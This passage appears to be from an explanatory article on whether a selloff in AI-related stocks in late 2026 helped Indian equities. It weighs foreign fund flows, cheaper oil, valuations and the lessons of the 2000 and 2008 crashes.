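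Even on 20 November, AI accounted for only part of the fall. Metal shares did worst, falling 1.8%, while gold dropped 4% and silver 6%. IT shares did better than the rest of the market, as they had in October. Investors often buy gold for safety, so its fall may mean that some were selling whatever they could to raise cash.

Even that morning, the Nifty stood at about 25,345, 14% above its close of 22,232 on 8 October. Over almost the same period, the S&P 500 lost more than 11%. An Indian investor who sold on 8 October because Dalio thought the AI bubble would burst would have been largely right about American AI shares but missed one of the best rallies of the year at home. The next day, Business Today's *Nifty's sharp comeback after market correction* (2026) asked fund managers what to buy.

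### Would an AI crash help Indian shares?

The argument that India gains when AI shares fall is older than Dalio's October speech. Christopher Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, said in February that foreign investors had left India as the "AI story" developed in other markets, according to Rediff's *'India Is A Reverse AI Trade Globally'* (2026). They moved their money to markets with large chip companies, of which India has very few. If those companies' shares lost their appeal, the money might come back.

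Foreign funds had withdrawn $33 billion from Indian shares since 2024, according to Republic World's *India Could Emerge as ‘Reverse AI Trade’*, which covered Wood's March report. In June, after the Nasdaq had dropped by about 5%, analysts in IANS's *Early signs of AI trade cooling down likely to trigger forex inflows* (2026) also argued that a cooling AI trade would probably bring foreign money into India. They were early, because Indian shares fell to new lows in the autumn.

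By November Indian shares were also cheap compared with their own past. Business Today's *India stocks cheapest in six years as Korea beats Sensex* (2026) reported that the brokerage CLSA thought the gap between Korean and Indian shares could persuade global investors to move money to India. Korean shares were 65 percentage points ahead of the Sensex for the year, even after falling sharply in October.

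Then prices began to move as Wood had suggested. By 16 November an index of Indian shares from the data company MSCI had risen 11% from its October low and gained more than $400 billion in value, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India to Benefit From Unwinding of AI Trade* (2026). The Indian government's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, expected the country to benefit further. Hedgeweek's *Indian equities rebound as global investors rotate away from AI stocks* also attributed the recovery to investors moving out of AI stocks.

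Money leaving AI shares can't easily explain the whole $400 billion gain. At Gabaix and Koijen's ratio of five to one, a gain of that size needs about $80 billion of new money, more than twice what foreigners had taken out between 2024 and March 2026. The ratio may be higher in India, but Indian buyers and better news about the economy probably caused much of the gain.

Cheaper oil was the most important piece of better news. Brent fell 16%, from $110 on 16 October to about $92 on 23 November, according to Prokerala's *India emerges as main beneficiary of market rotation away from AI-themed stock* (2026). Much of that drop followed the US midterm elections, which had also hurt American technology shares. The elections may therefore have pushed AI shares down and Indian shares up separately, even if nobody sold one to buy the other.

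There is some direct evidence of a switch, though. Cameron Systermans of the consultancy Marsh said that foreign money had returned to Indian shares in the three weeks before 23 November, but that it was unclear how long this would last.

The people who make this argument often stand to gain from it. SBI Funds, which sells Indian funds, wrote in November that the AI trade had "sucked in capital from most other assets" and that any weakening should send that capital elsewhere. But it also wrote in the same report that if AI revenues came into doubt, the damage could spread to US shares in general and to US economic growth.

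India would not be safe from that. American companies buy a large part of what Indian IT exporters sell, and they tend to delay new projects when their profits fall. If IT companies make up a tenth of the Nifty and lose 40% of their value, the index falls by 4% even if no other share moves. Global funds also have to repay their investors in a crash, and they may sell Indian shares simply because those are easy to sell.

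History mostly supports the pessimists. The Sensex lost more than half its value between February 2000 and September 2001 as the dot-com bubble collapsed, although a share-trading scandal in Mumbai made that fall worse. In 2008 the Sensex lost 52%, compared with 37% for the S&P 500. Both times, a crisis that began in America hurt Indian shares at least as much as most American ones.

Indian investors have more influence on the market now than they did then. Redman, a strategist at CLSA, argued in Business Today (2025) that India would hold up relatively well because local investors owned 85% of the market and cared less about high prices than foreigners did. They can absorb a lot of foreign selling if they keep buying every month. But the steep fall in small-company shares on 8 October suggested that local investors sell on bad days too.

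Indian shares could also fall sharply and still do "relatively well". If Korean shares fell by 50% and Indian shares by 25%, Redman would be right, but a saver with 100,000 rupees in an Indian index fund would have 75,000 left.

The November rally is weak evidence that Indian shares would rise in a crash on the scale of 2000 or 2008. In the autumn of 2026, US shares fell by only a little more than a tenth, the American economy kept growing, and oil became cheaper at a good time for India. A crash on that larger scale would probably reduce Indian exports and force foreign funds to sell.
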